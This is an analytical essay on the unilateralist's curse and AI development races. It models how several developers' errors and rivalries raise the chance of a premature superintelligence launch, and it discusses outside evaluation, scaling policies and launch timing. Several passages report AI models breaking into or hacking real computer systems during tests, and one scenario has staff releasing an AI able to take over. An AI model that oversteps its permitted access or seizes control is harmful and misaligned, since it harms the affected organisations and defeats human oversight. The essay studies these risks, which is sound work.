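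Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, several of which are judgments of degree. One is that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". A weaker supporting claim is that Anthropic's particular training methods are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. The company lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. It concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

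Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), checked this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but cut nothing. The researchers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

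The reviewers' reasoning matters more for a launch than their agreement, because a superintelligence would have none of the limits that reassured them. The case for launching it would have to rest on safeguards and alignment training, where they found the evidence weakest.

A second review had a similar result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had much fuller access this time, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR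 had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so those developers can't use it to correct their own estimates.

Outside checks can also reveal oversights. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three. Staff discovered a fourth only while assembling transcripts to share with METR, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An evaluator can be useful without being wiser than the developer, since preparing material for it may be enough to expose a mistake.

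The essay on digital minds gives a simple calculation of how much such checks could help. If ten organisations each judge a hard case wrongly 10 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that none of them acts by mistake. If internal criticism cuts the error rate to 7 per cent and outside criticism then cuts it to 3 per cent, that chance rises to 74 per cent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that an organisation changes its mind when a critic is right.

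### Who ends up founding an AI company

In the model, actors are as likely to underestimate a project's value as to overestimate it. This could be true of everyone who has thought about superintelligence but false of those who could launch one. Bostrom and colleagues mention the reason when discussing who should have a vote: some people who could have acquired the ability to carry out a project stopped because they judged it a bad idea.

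Suppose thirty equally capable teams consider whether to develop a system whose launch is truly worth −1. About five overestimate its value enough to think a launch worthwhile, and only those five build it. If they still rely on their original estimates when the system is ready, the risk of a launch is close to 100 per cent, rather than 58. A vote among the five would not help, because the twenty-five teams that correctly judged the launch not worthwhile would have no vote. What the five learn during development could still change their minds.

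Amodei's account of his own career fits this pattern. He writes that because safety had no easy answers, he once faced a "haunting question" about whether to work in the field at all. He decided that good choices could make the risks very small, and that a careful company could reduce the danger from the whole industry. Someone who concluded the opposite would probably not have founded Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei offers more assertion than argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

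Research on ordinary businesses supports the suspicion that people who start ventures are too optimistic. In *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (1988), Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked 2,994 new business owners about their prospects. Eighty-one per cent gave themselves at least a 7 in 10 chance of success, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Only 39 per cent gave such good odds to other businesses like their own. But these owners were judging their own profits, and excessive optimism about profits may not extend to the fate of humanity.

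The evidence on AI founders is anecdotal and mixed. Musk and Amodei are no more optimistic about the chance of catastrophe than the typical researcher in the survey. Their views can also change. In 2023, Amodei thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. By September 2026, the speed of progress and the OpenAI incident had convinced him that the industry must slow down. If founders are too optimistic, it is more likely to be about their own ability to control the danger than about how large the danger is. That kind of optimism is more worrying, because a developer would launch based on confidence in its own system.

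### Errors that developers share

Independence is the weakest of the five premises. Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and train their systems in similar ways. Amodei's strategy for the industry would make them more alike, since he hopes other companies will adopt whatever safety methods one company publishes. If a popular method has a hidden flaw, everyone who relies on it will be overconfident.

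The companies also share an evaluator. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the companies to count as independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models also had a common source. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet although they had been told they were in a simulation.

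*Correlation* measures how closely errors move together, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). It is 0.5 if each developer's error combines a part shared by all with a part unique to that developer, and the two parts have equal variance. The results below are for five actors and a project worth −1.

| Correlation between errors | Chance of a launch if any one can launch | Chance of a launch if a majority must favour it |
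|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 14% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

The curse is weaker when the actors' errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the risk falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, which is still two and a half times the risk with a lone actor. In the example with a true risk of 30 per cent, the chance that at least one of five actors launches falls from 37 to about 27 per cent.

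If the developers all think alike, as a critic might say, there is therefore less reason to worry about how many there are. But voting also helps less. As the correlation between their errors rises, the risk without a vote falls (middle column), while the risk with a vote rises (last column). A vote cuts the risk from 58 to 3 per cent if the errors are independent, but only from 41 to 11 per cent if half the variation is shared. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting corrects biases only if they are at least partly independent. At a correlation of 1, five developers are in effect one, and voting makes no difference.

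These figures also assume that the shared error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If all five developers are too optimistic by one standard deviation, and their remaining errors are independent, each has an even chance of favouring the project. Somebody then launches 97 per cent of the time, and a majority vote approves the project half the time. Adding outsiders who don't share the bias would help more than adding another developer.

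### Whether developers act on their own judgment

Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". A naive actor follows the same kind of rule, because it acts only on its own belief. Amodei clearly takes the danger seriously, and his sentence is about development rather than launch. But if several companies follow that rule, development stops only when the last one changes its mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a similar test for a smaller decision. According to Basu, he said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

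Firm commitments could replace this kind of judgment, but Anthropic has loosened its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a complaint by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's revised safety policy abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company respond to new facts, but it also lets the company talk itself into a launch that a fixed rule would have prevented.

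However, developers don't decide in isolation. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside every leading company, setting common limits on the pace of progress among democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has begun the first of these on its own. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the plan. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that the company calling for restraint is winning the race.

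Companies still make the final decision, despite the evaluators and the favourable responses. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. A developer might also launch against its own judgment because it fears a rival's system more, but the cause would then be rivalry rather than error.

### When the true value is clear

A common objection is that, even if the model is right, it is not much of a warning, because the curse does harm only when the project is bad, and extra developers help when it is good. If the true risk of catastrophe were 5 per cent and the acceptable limit 10 per cent, a lone developer would hold back by mistake 23 per cent of the time. With five developers, all of them would do so less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty could reasonably regard several independent developers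 as insurance against excessive caution.

On this view, those who want to build superintelligence think that extinction is less likely, or that the benefits are greater, and the dispute is an ordinary disagreement. But the model describes the part of the dispute that concerns facts. Some of the parties have estimated the danger wrongly, and where anyone can launch, those who have underestimated it the most determine whether a launch happens. The model as it stands doesn't cover disputes about how much a benefit is worth.

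The objection is stronger at the other extreme, where a project is so plainly terrible that nobody would be tempted to launch it. In the example, a true risk of 50 per cent lowers the chance of a launch by one of five developers to 7 per cent. That would be a small chance for an ordinary business mistake, but this launch would carry a 50 per cent risk to everyone's future. The 7 per cent figure also depends on the developers' estimates being fairly good. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the chance of a launch is about 52 per cent.

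A founder would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, and so has good reason to estimate the danger carefully. Careful estimates have smaller errors, but whether a launch happens still depends on the most favourable estimate.

### What institutions already handle

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), then a researcher at Oxford, accepted the mathematics and asked how often it matters in practice. He noted that many cities could probably afford to cool the planet with sulphates, yet it seems very unlikely that one would do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries have long experience of negotiating about such things. The talks are slow and tedious, but they make governments share information and compare estimates, which weakens the curse.

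Some institutions benefit from individual error. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because later stages of testing exist to find side effects. This holds even though many others are running such searches, which by the logic of the curse is a reason to hesitate. Similarly, a market needs entrepreneurs to try ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these ideas are worthless, but their backers bear most of the loss.

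Armstrong names three areas where this protection is thin. In each, he thinks, actors should take the curse into account themselves.

- **Tail risks** are small chances of an extreme disaster. They materialise so rarely that institutions don't learn from them. Researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them defended the work with internal reviews, with reviews by colleagues who shared their priorities, and with general appeals to the value of knowledge. Those methods had developed for ordinary research. Because there is little data on such disasters, estimates depend heavily on each person's theory and differ widely, which makes the curse worse.
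- **Under-regulated areas** have rules that don't work. Governments in the 1920s were in no position to catch the harm from leaded petrol, so its designer should have taken much more care.
- **New technologies** often have no rules at all. A large company can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators can't easily withdraw it.

Armstrong classed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, under all three. Ten years later, regulation has improved somewhat. California has a law on advanced AI, SB 53, which Anthropic supported, and six companies have signed the White House accord. But the accord is voluntary, Congress has passed no comparable law, and in November 2026 Amodei was still outlining what one might contain. Review methods also resemble those Armstrong criticised in virus research. Developers assess their own systems, and the best-known outside evaluator shares a building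 with some of their staff.

The malaria researcher can risk being wrong because later tests will catch the mistake. A developer can likewise rely on others during the early steps of delegation, while people can still find and reverse faults, but there is no later stage of testing once a sovereign superintelligence can no longer be recalled.

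## When launchers are rivals or want different things

In the basic model, every developer wants what is best for everyone, and none cares which one launches. A developer that holds back expects the world to stay as it is unless someone else makes a mistake. Real developers compete, and some of the people who work for them disagree about what a good future would contain. Such a developer has to compare launching with what its rivals might do if it holds back.

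### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that companies stay in the race partly because they think "If we don't do it, somebody else will", according to openparliament.ca. He also mentioned money, and the wish of some people in the industry to see AI replace humanity. Spelled out for a launch, the argument has four premises:

1. If we hold back, a rival will probably launch.
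2. The rival's launch would be worse than ours.
3. Launching first would prevent the rival's launch.
4. We have no better way to prevent it.

A developer that fears a rival's launch more than its own may conclude that it should launch, even though it thinks it would be best if nobody did. Whether this follows depends on how bad each launch would be and how likely the rival is to launch. Suppose the developer thinks its own launch would be worth −2 and its rival's −3, compared with 0 if nobody launches. If the rival has a 50 per cent chance of launching, holding back is worth 0.5 × −3 = −1.5, which is better than −2, so the developer should hold back. If the chance is 80 per cent, holding back is worth −2.4, so the developer should launch. In both cases it thinks the world would be better off without its system.

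Optimism can affect this comparison in two ways. In the table, the true values are −2 and −3, and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of launching.

| What the developer believes | Own launch | Holding back | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | −2 | −1.5 | Hold back |
| Its own system is better than it really is | −1.6 | −1.5 | Hold back |
| The rival's system is worse than it really is | −2 | −1.7 | Hold back |
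| Both | −1.6 | −1.7 | Launch |

Neither mistake is enough on its own, but a developer that makes one is likely to make the other, because both give it too favorable a view of itself. The developer can also overestimate the chance that its rival will launch.

Even without any bias, an actor who accepts the argument is far more likely to launch by mistake. A naive actor whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 would launch a system worth −2 only 2 per cent of the time. Once the actor compares its launch with its rival's, holding back is better by only 0.5, and the actor's estimate of that difference contains errors about both systems. If those errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, and the actor wrongly launches 33 per cent of the time. If five actors each make this comparison, the chance that at least one launches rises from 11 to 86 per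 cent.

The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If a developer has four rivals and each is ready to launch a third of the time, the chance that at least one of them does is 80 per cent. Holding back is then worth −2.4, and even a developer that makes no errors should launch. But at most one of five developers can be right that the other four are all more dangerous.

Joseph Rotblat reasoned this way about a German bomb, and later decided he had overestimated the threat. Developers today are in a similar position, since each knows its own precautions in detail and its rivals' mostly from what they publish. Their records don't make it obvious which of them is safest. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had attacked another company's systems, and that Google admitted in September that its Gemini models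 had hacked three companies. Anthropic's models had broken into real systems too.

Reckless companies can still be competent enough to matter. The first premise would be weaker if the most reckless rivals were not. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* gives two examples, both of which were and still are giants of competitive industries. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

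The third premise fails if several systems of similar strength already exist, because a new one might be unable to stop the next. The world would then have two bad launches where it might have had one. Krueger rejects the fourth premise. He thinks the companies are wrong to assume that nobody can stop the race, because the race depends on huge quantities of computer chips that governments could control.

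### Pivotal acts

A developer worried about its rivals could also use a powerful AI to stop them directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, calls this a *pivotal act*. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he describes it as a large task that prevents anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

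Yudkowsky's case resembles the worse-rival argument. If the most careful team builds a powerful AI and merely declines to misuse it, a less careful team will soon build another. A pivotal act is attractive because the AI needs to do only one thing, so it could be a genie rather than a sovereign. But Yudkowsky also thought that nobody had found an act that would solve the problem and was still weak enough for an obviously safe AI to perform.

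Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A team that intends to shut down every other project by force has to recruit people who can tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will distrust it. As the team grows, its members will start to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. If the team acquires a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before competitors can defend themselves. A government that learned of the plan might strike first.

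Critch also thinks that even if the world needs dangerous projects to stop, it doesn't follow that one team has to stop them in one act. A developer could use its technology to demonstrate the danger and leave governments to impose the restrictions. Yudkowsky was much more doubtful that governments would respond competently. He has since campaigned for an international ban, which would depend on governments acting together.

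A pivotal act changes who is most likely to act. In the basic model, pessimists about AI hold back, so widespread pessimism gives some protection. With a pivotal act, a team acts because it is pessimistic about everyone else's AI. The team that goes ahead will tend to be the one that trusts its rivals least and is most confident it can control its own system, and it may be wrong about either.

### A race in which nobody is mistaken

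Rivalry can cause a disaster even if every developer judges the danger correctly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

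A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. The n teams then settle on a level of safety as follows.

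1. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth s to it, and a rival's win at the same level of safety is worth s(1 − e). The gain from winning is the difference, se.
3. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. This costs it ε/n.
4. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

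This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is 1 − s. The results for μ = 1 are as follows.

| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Each team in this model knows exactly how much risk it is taking and makes no error, yet all would gain if everyone took less. Telling the actors the true value of a launch would end the unilateralist's curse but would not affect the race. The race would end if all enmity were removed, though this would not weaken the curse. Merging teams usually reduces both problems.

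Information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 4, the model gives a 20 per cent risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 45 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, while one that can't see its rivals has to guess how close they are. An outside evaluator's report may contain both evidence about how dangerous a system is, which would reduce the curse, and evidence about who is ahead, which could speed up the race.

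Actual developers face both problems at once. A team that underestimates the danger of shortcuts will take more of them, and is therefore more likely to finish first. The winner of the race thus tends to be a team that has misjudged the danger, much as the winner of an auction for an oil field tends to be a bidder that has overestimated how much oil it holds.

### People who raced in pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.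 The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, and tied players split the prize.

Each Unsafe choice raised the risk that a player who won or tied would lose everything. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For a player who chose Unsafe half the time, it was half as high. Players could see each other's choices, risk and progress.

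Two players who both chose Safe throughout a race of average length (nine rounds) would earn 59 units each. In the 90 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect to earn about 7 units each. Participants still chose Unsafe often, even in that group.

The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a person's general taste for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

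The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead went with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead went with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The researchers found all these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against treating them as causal.

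The game also differs from a superintelligence race in who bears the risk. In the game, a setback cost only the player who took the risk, so a careful loser kept their earnings. If a reckless launch could kill everyone, being careful would protect a developer much less. Fernández Domingos and Han studied people playing for small sums, and a board of directors might be more cautious. But if the finding that players respond to their rival's last move holds up, a developer has reason to consider how its rivals will respond to its own shortcuts.

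### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a version of the worse-rival argument. If one company paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments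 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For biological weapons, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. Second, governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, the strictest protections might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future requirements so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

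The February policy still contained promises to delay, but they depended on competitors. Anthropic would delay if it had a significant lead, for as long as it believed it had one. It would also delay to match its competitors' precautions if it had strong evidence that all of those at the frontier could make a strong case for their safety. The second condition is hard to meet, because one careless rival, or one that Anthropic wrongly thought careless, would release it from the promise. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of satisfying Anthropic, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time.

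The policy provides some protection against such self-serving judgments. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway, the risk report needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the chief executive. The company also promised to say publicly when its own models posed a significant risk in absolute terms.

The race model supports part of Anthropic's case. With five equal teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If one team withdraws, the risk falls to 75 per cent. A lone pause therefore achieves little, but it still reduces the risk. A pause can make things worse only if the team that withdraws is safer than those that remain, which every developer is tempted to believe about itself.

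Critics object to the broken promise as well as to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such commitment by an AI company worthless. He also asks why anyone else should promise to pause if Anthropic can't. Anthropic credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If a unilateral promise can influence competitors, withdrawing it may influence them too.

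Some cynics treat Anthropic's warnings about the danger of AI as a way to sell its products or shut out competitors. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Alexander is probably right that the fear is sincere. But a sincere developer can still overrate itself, and Anthropic keeps building AI partly because it fears what others will build.

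### When people want different things

Developers may disagree about which futures are good, as well as about the facts or who should win. Suppose two developers agree that a launch has a 60 per cent chance of leading to a future in which people flourish, and a 40 per cent chance of leading to one in which humanity dies out and vast numbers of happy AIs live on. Both value the first future at 10. One developer values the second at −100, while the other, who cares about happiness wherever it occurs, values it at 50. The expected value of the launch is therefore 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 100 = −34 for one developer and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 for the other. Sharing evidence won't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts.

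The basic model can represent actors who want different things if each actor's estimate contains a difference in values as well as a factual error. Suppose that a launch is worth −1 by the group's average values, and that factual errors and differences in values each have a standard deviation of 1. Each of five actors then favours the launch 24 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 75 per cent. If they shared all their evidence and eliminated every factual error, that chance would fall to 58 per cent, because the actor whose values most favour a launch would still decide for everyone.

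Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, believes that this danger already exists inside AI companies. His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) is about *total utilitarianism*, the view that the right action is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing. The theory gives no special weight to human beings, so if AIs could be conscious and could turn a given amount of energy into more happiness than people can, it would favour giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that describes a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and people get the rest.

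Hendrycks worries about a choice between certain human survival and a chance of something that utilitarians consider much better. He doesn't claim that anyone at these companies wants humanity to die out. In his main example, the public votes to keep people in control of society. Some utilitarians at a company think this would sacrifice an enormous amount of future happiness, so they release an AI that shares their values and can take over. They would be launching a sovereign superintelligence for the common good as they understand it, against the wishes of almost everyone it affected.

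There is little evidence of how common such views are. Hendrycks relies on estimates by one researcher, Critch, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because AIs would be fitter to survive. Most AI professionals will never be in a position to launch anything, but only a few would need to be. If the person with the final say at each of five companies had an independent 10 per cent chance of holding the first view, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them held it.

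A utilitarian can answer that the theory gives its followers strong reasons for caution. A superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would pursue whatever goals it had, and these would probably not include anyone's happiness, human or artificial. Someone who hopes for a universe full of happy AIs therefore needs the system to work as intended just as much as someone who wants people to survive. The two would disagree only about a system that did work, or about one likely to fail in a way that harmed people but left happy AIs behind. A utilitarian may also doubt that AIs can be happy at all. This answers much of the charge, but not the example of the vote, where the utilitarians believe their system works.

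Hendrycks recommends a different theory, Eigenism, under which people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an earlier post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, argues that this theory has absurd results of its own. Because Eigenism divides a fixed amount of concern among identical copies of a person, it implies that creating many more copies of someone in agony is barely bad if enough copies already exist. This objection makes Eigenism a doubtful replacement for utilitarianism, though it doesn't show that utilitarians are safe to put in charge of a launch.

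The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that all actors give everyone's interests the same weight and so want the same outcome. Under eigenism, developers would care most about those closest to them, so each would want a different outcome. An American and a Chinese company, for example, would have more reason to fear each other's success. In the race model, this would increase enmity, and with it the risk that the winner had cut corners on safety.

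Whether a launch that follows from unusual values is a mistake depends on whether moral views can be true or false. If they can, a developer can be wrong about what is valuable just as it can be wrong about what is safe, and the curse applies to both kinds of error. If they can't, the −1 in the example is only the group's average preference, and a developer who launches has made no error about value. The others would still have good grounds to object, because one person's values would have settled the future for all of them.

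## Choosing when to launch

A developer that refuses to launch a superintelligence today may still expect to launch one in 2040, after more years of safety research. Developers may therefore disagree more about when to launch than about whether to. Each estimates when the risk will have fallen enough that further delay would do more harm than good. If each then launches on its own date, the developer with the earliest estimate determines the launch date for everyone.

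### How early the first launch comes

Suppose the right date is 2040, and developers' estimates follow a bell curve centered on it, with a standard deviation of five years. A lone developer is as likely to launch late as early. With five developers, the earliest estimate is on average 1.16 standard deviations before the right date, so the launch comes 5.8 years early. With ten, the gap is 1.54 standard deviations, or 7.7 years.

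| Developers | Average launch | Chance of a launch more than five years early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | on time | 16% |
| 2 | 2.8 years early | 29% |
| 5 | 5.8 years early | 58% |
| 10 | 7.7 years early | 82% |
| 20 | 9.3 years early | 97% |

The percentages match those for a project worth −1 in the basic model, because in both cases somebody has to make an error of more than one standard deviation.

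These figures assume that developers' errors are independent, that nobody hurries to beat a rival, and that nobody revises their date. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the first of five developers launches 4.1 years early instead of 5.8. Rivalry would bring the launch forward. Revising the dates would usually make them more accurate, since developers learn more about their systems over time, and halving the scatter halves the average error. The 5.8-year figure also cannot apply if the right date is only three years away. In that case, there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of five developers thinks the date has already come.

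*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests acting later than seems best when the danger is acting too soon. In this example, each of the five developers would have to add 5.8 years to its own estimate. If only one did so, the first launch would still come about 5.2 years early.

### What waiting can buy

A company that can't undo an investment should generally want more than a positive expected value before it commits, because investing today gives up the valuable chance to decide later, when it knows more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, takes this rule from the economics of *real options*.

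Suppose a superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −30. Its developer can launch now or spend a year on tests that will show for certain which outcome to expect. The delay would reduce the benefit from 10 to 9.

1. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
2. Testing first, and launching only if the system is safe, is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2.
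3. The option to wait is therefore worth 5.2, even though launching now has a positive expected value.

The gain comes from the tests rather than the delay. A developer that waited a year, learned nothing and launched anyway would get 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 30 = 1.2, less than it would get by launching today. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* likewise distinguishes a firm that merely waits for better technology from one that runs a limited pilot and learns about its own operations. Imperfect tests would also help. If they caught only half of dangerous systems and never failed a safe one, testing first would still be worth 4.2.

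Developers who disagree about the danger can still agree to wait.

| Chance of disaster | Launch now | Never launch | Test for a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 0 | 8.55 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 7.2 |
| 50% | −10 | 0 | 4.5 |

If the developers had to choose between launching today and never launching, the first two would launch and the third would not. But all three do best by testing first. Only a developer that put the chance of disaster below about 3 per cent would rather launch at once.

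The developers would no longer agree if the test results couldn't change one developer's decision, or if delay reduced the benefit too much. If the tests caught only half of dangerous systems, the third developer would refuse to launch even a system that had passed, so the tests would be of no use to it. The first developer would stop favouring the tests if a year's delay reduced the benefit by more than about 16 per cent.

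Waiting is also worth less if somebody else may launch in the meantime. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which developers learn about safety by waiting, and compares the gains from launching first with those from following. In the example above, suppose a rival's launch would be worth −10 and would rule out any later launch. The second developer should then launch now if it thinks the rival is more than 30 per cent likely to launch within the year.

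### The case against a long wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), gives the most detailed argument that delay does serious harm. Bostrom is one of the three philosophers who named the unilateralist's curse. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An *impersonal* view would also count everyone who might be born later. On the person-affecting view, human extinction is terrible because it would kill everyone now alive, but the loss of all future generations does not make it any worse.

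About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to a dangerous operation for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

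In a second model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Everyone has a 2.5 per cent annual chance of dying before the launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth annually. The first year of waiting cuts it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and each of them had an 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch, so waiting also lowers the overall chance of survival by 2 points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the first year gains 5 points and loses 1.25, so the best delay is much longer.

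The best delay in years is t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where p₀ is the risk of launching today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by a proportion g each year, r = −ln(1 − g). If t* is negative, launching at once is best.

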